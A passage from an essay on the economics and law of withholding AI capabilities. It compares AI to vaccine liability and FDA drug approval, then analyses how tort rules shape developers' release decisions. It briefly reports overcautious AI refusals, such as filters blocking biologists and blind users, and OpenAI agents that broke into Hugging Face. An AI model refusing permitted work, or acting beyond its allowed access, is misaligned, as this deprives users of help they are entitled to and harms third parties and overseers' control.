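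Another reason many disabled people object to QALYs is that if blindness lowers the weight of a year of life, extending a blind person's life by a year counts for less than extending a sighted person's. That objection is strongest when an agency is deciding whose life to prolong. It has less force when the question is how much a tool improves the lives of people who are already blind, but the weights can still be wrong. Many surveys ask the general public to imagine a disability, and sighted people tend to think blindness is worse than blind people say it is. Their answers could exaggerate the value of a tool that partly makes up for blindness.

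For face descriptions, it may be better to ask users how satisfied they are with their social lives, their independence and their lives overall, with and without the tool. From 25 September 2023, Be My Eyes gave about another 10 per cent of its users access to Be My AI each day. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have compared users who had the tool with those still waiting, although a gap of a few days would have shown only the early effects.

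## Vaccines and drug approval, where both costs have been measured

Nobody has measured what blind users lost when OpenAI blocked face descriptions, or what biologists lost because of Fable 5's filter. In medicine, economists have estimated the losses to producers and to everyone else when a product is late or missing. Their estimates come from two American cases. Lawsuits drove most makers of the whooping-cough vaccine out of the market in the 1980s, and slow government reviews delayed new drugs for decades.

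### Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine

In the early 1980s, American children routinely received DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Some parents believed that the pertussis component had given their children seizures or permanent brain damage, and by the mid-1980s families were filing more than 200 lawsuits a year. The makers had to fight or settle these claims, though later research cast doubt on many of them. Two of the three American makers stopped selling DTP, and the country ran short of it.

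Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, estimated how much the lawsuits added to the price of DTP by comparing it with the price of the vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone. The pertussis component costs very little to make, so if DTP's price rises much faster than the other vaccine's, the gap is mostly the cost of liability. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) reports that liability, at its peak, made up about 90 per cent of DTP's price, so the vaccine sold for about ten times what it would have cost without the lawsuits.

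A family that paid this price was in effect also buying insurance, because it could sue if the vaccine injured its child. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, tried to measure how much families valued that insurance, and concluded that having to buy it left them worse off. The paper's best estimate is that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about a million.

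Other people lost some protection too, since a child who is immune to whooping cough is less likely to give it to a baby. The maker earns nothing from that benefit. As an invented example, suppose a dose costs $2 to make, sells for $2.50, and is worth $60 to the child and $40 to other people. One dose in 500,000 causes a serious injury, for which the maker pays $5 million, or $10 a dose on average. If the maker withdraws the vaccine, society loses $98 of value a dose, after production costs, and avoids $10 of harm. At a price of $2.50, the maker withdraws it anyway, because it gives up only 50 cents of profit a dose and avoids paying the full $10.

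It could instead charge $12.50 and stay in business. Parents who valued the vaccine at less than that would refuse it, even though each refusal would also cost other people $40.

DTP's price rose, but a price can cover future lawsuits only if someone can predict them. The National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) said that vaccine injuries fell under state law, so up to 51 sets of rules could apply. *Regulation* magazine's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) objected to two 1984 verdicts based on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. A maker could therefore lose in court for selling what health officials recommended. Some legal scholars doubted that lawsuits were the main reason companies left the market. The National Academies also noted that few people had tried to measure the problem.

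### The compensation fund

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which took full effect in 1988. A family that thinks a vaccine has injured its child must now apply to a federal programme before it can sue the maker. The family doesn't have to show that the maker did anything wrong. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose they must appear. If the child's case matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause. Otherwise, the family has to prove it. A family that rejects the programme's decision can still sue, but only on limited grounds.

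A tax on each dose pays for the awards. The tax is 75 cents for each disease the dose protects against, so a vaccine against three diseases is taxed $2.25. When a maker sells a dose, it therefore knows roughly what injuries will cost it and can include that in the price.

The shortage of the mid-1980s ended, and companies later introduced new childhood vaccines. It is hard to tell how much of this the Act caused, because the government also began paying for more vaccinations in the 1990s. Even with the Act in place, several childhood vaccines ran short again in 2001 and 2002, partly because one company stopped making tetanus vaccines.

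Protecting makers from lawsuits could also have made them less careful. *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?* (2013) describes two opposing views. Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, argues that lawsuits add an important layer of safety, while Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that they are an unnecessary expense for companies a regulator already supervises. The second view depends on the regulator enforcing a higher standard than a company would choose to avoid lawsuits, in which case lawsuits raise prices without making the product safer.

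Claimants have complained about several features of the programme. The Act limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000, with no adjustment for inflation, and gives families three years from the first symptoms to apply. The health department can also change the table. In 1995 it narrowed its definition of encephalopathy, a disorder of the brain, to exclude lasting seizure disorders. A boy named Andrew had such a disorder, and his family's claim failed at a hearing in 1998 because his symptoms no longer qualified. The department had some scientific grounds for the change, since the evidence that the vaccine caused lasting epilepsy was weak. But families had given up much of their right to sue in return for a programme that was supposed to be quick and generous, and some ended up with neither a lawsuit nor an award.

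### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962 a company had to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to block it. That year Congress removed the deadline, also required companies to prove that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over how they tested it. The number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70.

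Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out whether patients had gained or lost. He first checked whether the fall in new drugs could be a coincidence. His model, fitted to earlier data and based mainly on the size of the drug market, predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The United States also fell behind Britain. In 1960–61 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but in 1966–71 it introduced only 0.52 times as many.

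Peltzman then estimated the demand for new drugs from their prices and market shares, and calculated

consumer surplus = ½ × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price) × quantity sold

By this measure, one year's new drugs gave patients an annual surplus of $51.9 million before the law changed and $9.9 million afterwards. Patients lose the difference of $42 million every year for as long as the missing drugs would have been in use. At a 10 per cent discount rate, that loss has a present value of $420 million, and each new year's missing drugs add another loss of the same size.

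Congress wanted to save patients money on drugs that didn't work, so Peltzman had to subtract any such savings. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, sales would have dropped as the doctors found out. But new drugs from 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of their markets a year after launch and the same share three years later. He put the waste at only $0.4 million in the first year. His final estimate was a net loss to patients of $330 million to $400 million a year, roughly equal to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

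Steady sales are good evidence that a drug works only if doctors can tell whether it does. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, points out that doctors neither take the drugs nor pay for them, and that they learn little from experience without large controlled trials. A useless drug for an illness that usually clears up by itself could sell well for years. Peltzman partly answered this objection by using the American Medical Association's evaluations to identify drugs that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. Those launched before the change in the law had lost about 13 per cent of their market share a year, so doctors were learning something.

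The same evaluations give a rough idea of how selective the new rules were. Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as doubtful, and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. If these proportions held for all new drugs, and 41 a year would have been introduced without the rules instead of the actual 16, the rules kept out about 81 per cent of doubtful drugs and 56 per cent of good ones. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, that is a Targetedness Ratio of about 1.5 if each lost drug mattered equally. The rules were somewhat more selective than the arbitrary quota Peltzman compared them to.

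The FDA and its supporters in the Senate attacked Peltzman's findings at hearings in 1973. According to Seidman, the agency said that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years, and that it did not know how to put a dollar value on a human life. Peltzman later replied that the agency's definition of "important" was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly challenged him to name one significant drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist and his estimate included drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody could name.

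He mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which suited some asthma patients better than the American alternative. Practolol later turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use. So although he gave practolol as an example of a harmful delay, that delay also protected people.

The FDA took the pharmacologist William Wardell more seriously. He compared individual drugs in the United States and Britain and concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by being more cautious. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some foreign drugs were somewhat more effective, safer or more convenient. But an economist who worked for a government review panel thought the evidence was too weak for a firm judgement on the overall effect of the 1962 law. Peltzman's article left out drug safety, so it could not settle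 the question by itself.

### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency agreed to rule on most applications within six months for high-priority drugs and within twelve months, later ten, for the rest. By 2004 the fee for a full application was about $618,000 in 2007 dollars.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated how much patients and producers gained from the faster reviews. They combined American drug sales data and records of drugs later withdrawn with the FDA's review times, which show how much sooner drugs arrived. They give a range for patients' gains because the amount depends on how much market power producers have while their patents last. A company that can charge a high price keeps more of the value of an earlier launch, which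 leaves less for patients.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Producers' gain | $7 billion | $11 billion |
| Patients' gain | $7 billion | $20 billion |
| Total gain | $14 billion | $31 billion |
| Total gain ÷ producers' gain | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Equivalent in years of life | 140,000 | 310,000 |

The social gain was thus two to nearly three times the private gain, and producers kept 35 to 50 per cent of it. The ratio could be as low as 1.6 if high profits go with low gains for patients, or as high as 3.9 if low profits go with high gains. At any of these ratios, producers keep a much larger share than the 3 per cent that Nordhaus estimated for innovation in general. Patents probably explain much of the difference, because they delay the cheap copies that most users eventually benefit from.

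These are totals for producers as a group. A single company could gain more from an early launch than the group does, because it would take some sales from competitors. Peltzman estimated that about 86 per cent of new drugs' sales replaced sales of old drugs.

To estimate the harm, Philipson and colleagues looked at drugs that companies submitted under the new system and that later came off the market for safety reasons. They calculated that at most about 56,000 years of life were lost. They call this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. The estimate could still miss harm from unsafe drugs that stay on the market because nobody has noticed the problem.

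In both columns of the table, the total gain divided by the years of life gained is $100,000 a year. The gain of at least 140,000 years is therefore the economic gain in another unit and includes producers' profits, which makes it less directly comparable to the 56,000 years lost. Patients' gains alone would be equivalent to 70,000 to 200,000 years, still more than the upper bound on the loss.

At a higher value of $300,000 per year of life, losing 56,000 years would cost $16.8 billion, more than the low estimate of the total gain. But that compares the smallest gain with an exaggerated loss. Philipson and Sun summarise the total gain as $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost as at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. On either set of figures, faster reviews were probably worthwhile.

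In 2012 Congress introduced similar fees for generic drugs, the cheap copies that rivals sell after a patent expires, yet the median time to approve one rose from 32 to 42 months by 2015. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, suggests that the 1992 fees worked better because they benefited manufacturers, patients and the FDA together, whereas faster generic approval moves money from holders of expired patents to consumers.

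### Visible harm and invisible delay

People injured by a drug the FDA approved can testify, and reporters can trace their injuries to the agency's decision. The people a delayed drug would have saved usually can't be identified, and most of their families never learn that a better treatment was waiting for approval. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a new drug. According to Seidman, he also said that hearings criticising approvals had been too numerous to count.

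An official in this position has a reason to keep asking for more tests. Suppose a new drug would save 100 lives a month, and extra testing would find side effects that would otherwise kill people. The first extra month of testing would prevent 480 of these deaths, and each later month would prevent half as many as the month before. The best time to stop is after three months, because a fourth would prevent 60 deaths from side effects and cause 100 from delay. An official who gives deaths from delay a tenth as much weight as deaths from side effects would continue for six months. The three additional months would prevent 105 deaths and cause 300.

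Officials don't always err in this direction. Patients can make themselves visible, as people with AIDS did when they protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988. Seidman describes how eleven FDA scientists told Congress in 1974 that their superiors supported them when they recommended approving a drug but harassed them when they questioned one. The law of 1992 also shows that Congress can favour speed, at least when an industry asks for it.

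An AI developer faces part of the same asymmetry. If someone uses its model to attack a hospital, investigators may trace the attack to the developer. If its filter stops a chemist from finding a drug, no patient will know whom to blame. But a developer differs from a regulator because it can earn money by releasing a product. Both decisions fit a simple rule, which is to release only if

benefit of release ÷ harm from release > v ÷ w

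where v is the share of the harm that counts against the decision-maker and w is the share of the benefit that counts in its favour. Society would release whenever the ratio of benefit to harm is above 1. A regulator that gets half of the blame and a twentieth of the credit would require a ratio of 10. In the earlier invented example, Developer A bore 40 per cent of the harm and 16 per cent of the social cost of withholding, so it would require a ratio of 2.5. Developer B would accept a ratio of only 0.1, because most of the sales it stood to lose would have gone to rivals. The asymmetry therefore pushes a regulator towards delay, while a developer can err in either direction.

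Some of the costs of withholding AI are also easier to see than the costs of delaying a drug. A biologist whose question Fable 5 blocked knew immediately and could complain. The June 2026 shutdown prompted a lawsuit and a letter of protest. But nobody outside OpenAI could point to a task that GPT-6.1 Astra would have completed, because OpenAI never released the model.

The asymmetry is therefore probably strongest for capabilities that a developer never offers, and for benefits that would have reached people who are not its customers. Anthropic unblocked elementary biology before professional research, which fits this, since the elementary refusals drew widespread mockery. But this is weak evidence because the elementary questions were also the safest to unblock.

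### Differences between medicines and AI models

A patent can stop rivals from copying a drug for years, so if the maker launches a year late, patients usually wait the whole year for that drug. AI developers often catch up with one another within months, so applying the drug figures to AI would tend to overstate the social cost of a long delay.

Patients have some substitutes, including older drugs for the same condition, but not all are safe. Mulligan argues that delays in approving COVID-19 vaccines led some people to use unproven remedies outside the FDA's control. Similarly, when a careful AI developer turns someone away, that person may switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

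Drug companies also have to test whether their products work. The last stage of trials usually involves more than 1,000 patients, and researchers can compare those who got the drug with those who didn't. AI developers test their models' abilities before release, but they rarely measure how much a model helps working scientists. A drug regulator can therefore weigh measured benefits against measured side effects, while a developer deciding whether to block virology questions has to guess at the benefits and harms of answering them.

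A drug's side effects fall mostly on the people who take it. A patient with a serious illness can accept a risk for a chance of recovery, and a doctor can advise against it. Strangers harmed by the misuse of an AI model have no such choice and are harder to compensate. A vaccine fund can use a table of injuries to decide claims because doctors know which child received which dose, and the listed injuries appear within a set time. After an attack involving AI, an investigator may be unable to tell which model helped the attacker or whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

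The estimate of 56,000 lost years of life is also based on drugs that had been in use long enough for their dangers to show. A similar estimate for AI would have to rely on past incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It would leave out an engineered pandemic, because none has happened, even though preventing one is Anthropic's main reason for blocking virology questions.

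## Liability for harm without credit for benefit

Vaccine makers have a compensation fund, but AI developers face ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm its models cause, it would show the right amount of restraint if it also collected all the benefit. Developers don't collect all the benefit, so full liability can make one developer withhold a capability that would benefit society overall, while another keeps selling one that does more harm than good.

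### The premise behind full liability

The standard argument compares negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, with strict liability, under which it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In Shavell's classic analysis, *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), both rules can make injurers careful, but only strict liability makes them consider how much of a risky activity to engage in. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. If he drives carefully, he isn't negligent, so he isn't liable for the extra risk to pedestrians. Under strict liability, he would take the long route only if his enjoyment outweighed the expected harm to other people.

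The argument works because the driver gets all the enjoyment. A developer gets only some of its model's value, and the law does little to make up the difference. *Torts and Restitution* (Cooter and Porat 2019) points out that tort law usually makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, while restitution law doesn't entitle them to payment for benefits nobody asked them to provide.

An earlier article by the same two scholars contains a formula that makes the premise explicit. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, discusses it:

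m − qd = b − ph

Here m is the actor's reward from a little more of the activity, q is the chance of having to pay damages, d is the amount of the damages, b is the benefit to society, p is the chance of harm and h is the size of the harm. If the actor collects the whole benefit (m = b) and pays whenever harm occurs (q = p), damages should equal the harm. Otherwise, rearranging gives

expected damages = expected harm − benefit the actor fails to collect

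The premise is more reasonable for small decisions than for large ones. When a competitive firm sells one more subscription, the price is close to what that subscription is worth to its buyer. When a developer withholds a capability, every user loses it, including those who valued it at far more than the price. Full liability may therefore work tolerably well when a firm is deciding how much to sell, but badly when it is deciding whether to sell at all.

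### The thresholds for A and B

Developer A, one of the two hypothetical developers introduced at the start, would lose $40 million in profit by withholding its capability. Withholding would have a social cost of $250 million and avert $150 million of harm, so release is better for society. But A releases only if it expects to pay less than $40 million in liability, about 27 per cent of the harm. Under full liability it would expect to pay $150 million, so it withholds.

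Developer B would also lose 40 by withholding, but the social cost would be only 12 and withholding would avert 30 of harm, so society would be better off if B withheld. B does so only if it expects to pay more than 40 in liability, about 133 per cent of the harm (40 ÷ 30). Under full liability it pays 30, so it goes on selling. Full liability therefore makes A too cautious and leaves B not cautious enough, even though both pay for every dollar of harm.

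Those thresholds apply only when the harm is 150 or 30. A court that had to fix a percentage before knowing the size of the harm would need to set it at the developer's share of the social cost, which is 16 per cent for A and 333 per cent for B. Cooter and Porat's formula requires more, because it makes the developer's payoff equal to society's. A would have to receive 60 for releasing its capability, and B would have to pay 58. No court can order a victim to pay the defendant, so damages alone could not give A the 60.

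### Harm that a rival's model would have done

The thresholds assume that damages equal the harm averted, which excludes harm that misusers would have done anyway with another company's model. Courts might include that harm in damages. If a hospital can prove that an attacker used B's model, B may argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's. The argument is relevant because liability in tort generally depends on whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, but it would be hard to prove and might not appeal to a jury.

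A similar problem arises in medicine. Hylton takes an example from Cooter and Porat in which an obstetrician must choose between a vaginal birth and a caesarean. The vaginal birth carries a 10 per cent chance of a harm valued at $200, and the caesarean carries a 10 per cent chance of a different harm valued at $300. The doctor mistakenly chooses the caesarean and the harm occurs. If a court awards $300, it holds the doctor liable for the whole injury, although the mistake raised the potential harm by only $100.

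Suppose misusers do 60 of harm with B's model, and would do 30 of it with rivals' models if B withheld. Withholding still averts 30 of harm, but a court that ignores substitutes holds B liable for all 60. B's threshold falls from 133 per cent to 67 per cent (40 ÷ 60), so full liability now makes B withhold, which is the better outcome for society.

B makes the right choice only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. Its private cost of withholding is 28 larger than the social cost, mainly because it includes sales that would move to rivals. Its damages are 30 larger than the harm averted because they include harm that misusers would cause through rivals instead. If misusers would have caused 55 of the 60 in harm anyway, withholding would avert only 5 of harm at a social cost of 12, and B should release. But B would still withhold, because the court would still charge it 60 for releasing.

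If misusers have no substitute for A's capability either, counting this harm leaves A's damages at 150, and A remains too cautious.

Hylton thinks courts should analyse causation more carefully, so that the obstetrician pays only for the harm the mistake added. That is sensible in medicine, but for AI it would remove the excess liability that happens to restrain developers like B and change nothing for developers like A.

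How a developer releases its model also affects what victims can prove. A company that hosts its own model can monitor use and cut customers off, as Commey notes, and its logs may later show what an attacker did. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no record of what people do with their copies. Courts could therefore make hosted developers pay for more harm than withholding the model would have averted, and open-weight developers pay for almost none of the harm that withholding would have averted.

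### A bank with a head start

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) asks how early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, should work with liability. In his model, liability acts on the defender rather than the developer.

A bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. During a defensive window, only the bank has the AI model, which gives it time to remove flaws before an attack begins. Liability for harm determines how much effort the bank puts into removing them.

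Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability, even when the bank has a head start. Full liability would make the bank take all of the harm into account, and stronger liability makes it repair more flaws. But an attacker who expects the flaws to disappear will hurry to find one first, so the bank's extra spending can exceed the reduction in expected harm.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. A breach would do $100 million of harm, and its probability depends on what the bank spends and how fast the attacker works:

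| Bank's spending | Attacker works at usual pace | Attacker hurries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 40% | 46% |
| $6 million | 20% | 26% |
| $12 million | 10% | 16% |

A bank liable for half the harm spends $6 million, because spending another $6 million would save it less than that. A bank liable for all the harm spends $12 million. If the attacker hurries only when the bank spends $12 million, the cost to society in spending and expected harm is $26 million under half liability (6 + 20) and $28 million under full liability (12 + 16).

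If the bank has a two-month window to finish its repairs before the attacker gets the model, hurrying no longer helps the attacker. Full liability then costs only $22 million (12 + 10) and becomes the better rule. This matches Gans's result that lengthening the window never lowers the optimal level of liability, and that a long enough window makes full liability optimal in the main case he studies.

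A window has its own cost, because everyone else has to wait for the model. Suppose general access is worth v million dollars a month for 24 months, and that without the model there would be no breach and nothing for the bank to spend. The net value of each policy is:

| Policy | Net value, $ millions | Best when v is |
|---|---:|---|
| Withhold from everyone | 0 | below 1 |
| Two-month window, full liability | 22v − 22 | between 1 and 2 |
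| Immediate release, half liability | 24v − 26 | above 2 |

Gans also finds that choosing the window and the liability together leads to withholding, staged access or immediate release. More valuable general access can strengthen the case for both a shorter window and weaker liability. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best policy in more cases, but the window doesn't have to be longer.

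His policy results apply when initial exposure is small enough, meaning roughly that the attacker has little to exploit at the start. That may be true of a bank that has audited its software for years, but perhaps not of the open-source programs that Anthropic scanned with Mythos Preview. The volunteers who maintain many of those programs could hardly pay damages, and liability might lead them to stop.

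In the model, a bank would have less reason to repair its own software if Anthropic had to compensate it in full for a breach. This is a reason for caution about making developers pay for every breach. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a law review article, finds several reasons to prefer strict liability but accepts that victims' own conduct is a reason to keep negligence.

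Developers may choose staged access without legal pressure. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, releasing early to defenders is the developer's best strategy in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations. This result is only limited reassurance because the simulations rely on estimates elicited from language models. The paper also leaves for later work how to bring the developer's private cost of delay into line with society's.

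### Negligence or strict liability

Courts can account for an activity's benefits to outsiders by choosing the liability rule instead of adjusting damages. Hylton argues that they mostly apply negligence when those benefits roughly balance the harm to outsiders, and strict liability when the harm is far greater. Driving is an example of the first kind. Each driver endangers others but also makes the road safer by being there, because robbers prefer empty roads. *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (Hylton 2008) adds that the choice of rule depends on how far people impose similar risks on one another.

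Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, also claims that benefits explain the law. In his account, the rules a court applies depend on whether the person who caused the harm sought a private or a public benefit. A company that sells vaccine research tools for profit is hard to place in either group.

Under a negligence rule, if a court weighs everyone's benefits, it will find the release reasonable because the capability creates 250 of value and 150 of harm. A then expects to pay nothing, so it releases. But if A thinks there is more than a 27 per cent chance that a jury will wrongly find it negligent, its expected damages exceed 40 and it withholds.

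However, Hylton's own test might put A under strict liability. He doubts that medical care has unusually large external benefits, because patients know they are getting more than they pay for and the market takes that into account. By the same reasoning, A's 150 of consumer surplus would not count as an external benefit, leaving only the 60 of spillovers to weigh against 150 of harm. A court could reasonably disagree about whether 150 "far outweighs" 60, but if it decided that it does, it would apply strict liability and A would withhold. The test is better suited to broad activities such as driving than to a decision to remove a product from the market.

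Ramakrishnan defends negligence for AI partly because a general-purpose technology is likely to have large external benefits. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. Strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft. In another example, a developer decides how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, its model will refuse far more often than it should.

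His main objection to negligence is that, in practice, mistaken verdicts, legal fees and pressure to settle can make even a careful developer too cautious. Judges may therefore need to dismiss weak claims early, as they already do for other sellers. Courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have valid driving licences. A similar rule for AI would help A, but it would remove B's only legal reason to hold back.

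### Subtracting benefits from damages

A court could also keep the usual rules and reduce the damages. In *Offsetting Benefits* (2014), Porat and Posner consider an act that causes 100 of harm and a separate benefit of 80. The net social cost is 20, so the wrongdoer should generally bear 20. If the benefit went to a third party, the wrongdoer could pay the victim 100 and recover 80 from whoever benefited.

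American courts already subtract benefits from damages in some cases. Under the Restatement, the leading summary of tort law, a benefit reduces damages if it affects the same interest as the harm. A surgeon who loses income because of a defamatory claim but earns large lecture fees from the publicity has to subtract the fees. Benefits to a different interest generally don't count. In one case, a trespasser flooded someone's land and the owner sold ice from the flood water. The court did not let the trespasser subtract the owner's profit from the damages. Porat and Posner find that the rules are inconsistent when the benefit goes to a third party, as most of A's benefits would.

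They would allow an offset only if the wrongful act made the benefit more likely, the offset would not encourage victims or beneficiaries to neglect precautions, and the court can measure the benefit. Under the first condition, if a careless driver injures a woman on her way to the airport and the flight she misses crashes, the driver still owes her for the injury, because an accident of that kind could just as easily have put her on a doomed plane. They think courts are right to be reluctant to allow offsets, though they would allow more than courts do now.

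A's release causes 150 of harm and benefits customers and third parties by 210, so A would pay nothing if all the benefit were offset against the harm. But the hospital that was attacked would recover nothing because biologists elsewhere had gained. Making the biologists and their future patients repay A would be fairer to the hospital, but nobody could find most of them.

The same method fails for B, because B's release gives customers and third parties only 7. Subtracting that reduces B's damages from 30 to 23. To make B's payoff match society's, a court would have to add the 35 that B takes from rivals, but tort law does not compensate companies for customers they lose to fair competition.

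The following table compares the rules, assuming that courts judge negligence correctly and, as before, that misusers do 60 of harm with B's model, half of which would happen anyway.

| Rule | A pays | A's choice | B pays | B's choice |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| No liability | 0 | releases | 0 | releases |
| Strict liability for harm averted | 150 | withholds | 30 | releases |
| Strict liability for all harm done with the model | 150 | withholds | 60 | withholds |
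| Strict liability for harm averted, less benefits to users and third parties | 0 | releases | 23 | releases |
| Negligence, damages for harm averted | 0 | releases | 30 | releases |
| Negligence, damages for all harm done with the model | 0 | releases | 60 | withholds |

Only the last rule gets both decisions right. It also works if withholding B's model would avert only 5 of harm, because releasing the model would then be reasonable and B would owe nothing. The rule is hard for a court to apply, because the court has to subtract the effects of substitutes when it decides whether the release was reasonable, but ignore substitutes when it sets the damages. A jury could easily take B's many customers as proof that its model is valuable to society, even though nearly all of them could buy something similar elsewhere.

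### The case for treating AI like dynamite

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants stricter rules. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities because they are uncommon and can do great harm even when people are careful.

Weil argues, in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, that courts deciding negligence consider only whether the defendant failed to take a precaution. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's harmful behaviour, a court can't identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.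 Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. The developers say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued over its chatbot.

Ramakrishnan seems right about what courts can do. Weil's concern still has some merit, because a court may hesitate to call an entire product unreasonable when millions of people use it safely.

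Existing law makes Weil's proposal difficult for courts to adopt. Courts generally apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, which is why gun makers haven't been held liable under it. The most recent Restatement also excludes any activity in common use. As more companies build models that can find serious software flaws, a developer can more easily argue that its own model isn't unusual. Legislatures could override both limits, but they would have to decide which capabilities count. The ability to attack a power grid clearly would, but it isn't obvious whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code should.

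The limit on sellers' liability matters less when the developer is the one using the model. OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it was closer to the person setting off the dynamite than to the shop that sold it. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) proposes strict liability in response to an OpenAI incident. If the rule applied only to internal tests, it would give developers a reason to run them safely without reducing the benefits of a public release.

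Strict liability would make A withhold public releases. Weil and Shavell both respond that governments should keep strict liability for harm and subsidise activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy doesn't change decisions about individual answers. Suppose an answer about a medicine is worth $2 to the user and earns the developer 1 cent, but has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $100,000 injury. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose 9 cents by answering. A billion-dollar grant wouldn't change that loss, because the developer would get the grant whether or not the model answered. A payment of 10 cents per answer would offset the loss, but someone would have to decide which answers qualified.

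### Defendants who cannot pay

A court can't collect more from a company than the company has. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, and it weakens strict liability most where the danger is greatest. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns below show the consequences, in millions of dollars, if the developer is strictly liable but can lose only its $5 billion.

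| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would be far better for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a stronger reason to do more, because a company that takes reasonable care can escape liability. His figures only partly support this. If courts required the advanced regime, complying would cost $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the developer expects to lose with the basic one. If they required the comprehensive regime, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to ignore the rule and risk bankruptcy. It would need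 at least $30 billion in assets for complying to make sense.

The largest developers are worth much more than that, and Anthropic, at over $900 billion, could at least on paper pay for a $200 billion catastrophe. The problem is more serious for smaller companies, including some that publish open-weight models, and for harms in the trillions.

Limited assets can also lead to a good decision by accident. Suppose A's 150 of expected harm consists of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $150 billion disaster, and A is worth less than $40 billion. Even under full strict liability, A expects to pay less than 40, so it releases, which is the better outcome for society. But A has too little reason to make the release safe, and victims of a disaster would go largely uncompensated.

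When a developer's model causes a small harm that could have been much larger, Weil would have the court add punitive damages to account for catastrophes the developer could never pay for. Suppose one misuse does $1 trillion of harm for every 1,000 that do $10 million each, and the developer could pay only $50 billion of the $1 trillion. Spreading the remaining $950 billion over the 1,000 smaller cases would add $950 million to each.

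That charge is 95 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. A charge of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than a tenth of the calculated amount. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, whereas Weil's charge would depend on the size of the risk. For an ordinary capability, even a modest multiple could help with B, which withholds once its damages exceed 133 per cent of the harm. But it would make A's excessive caution worse.

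### What courts charge for now

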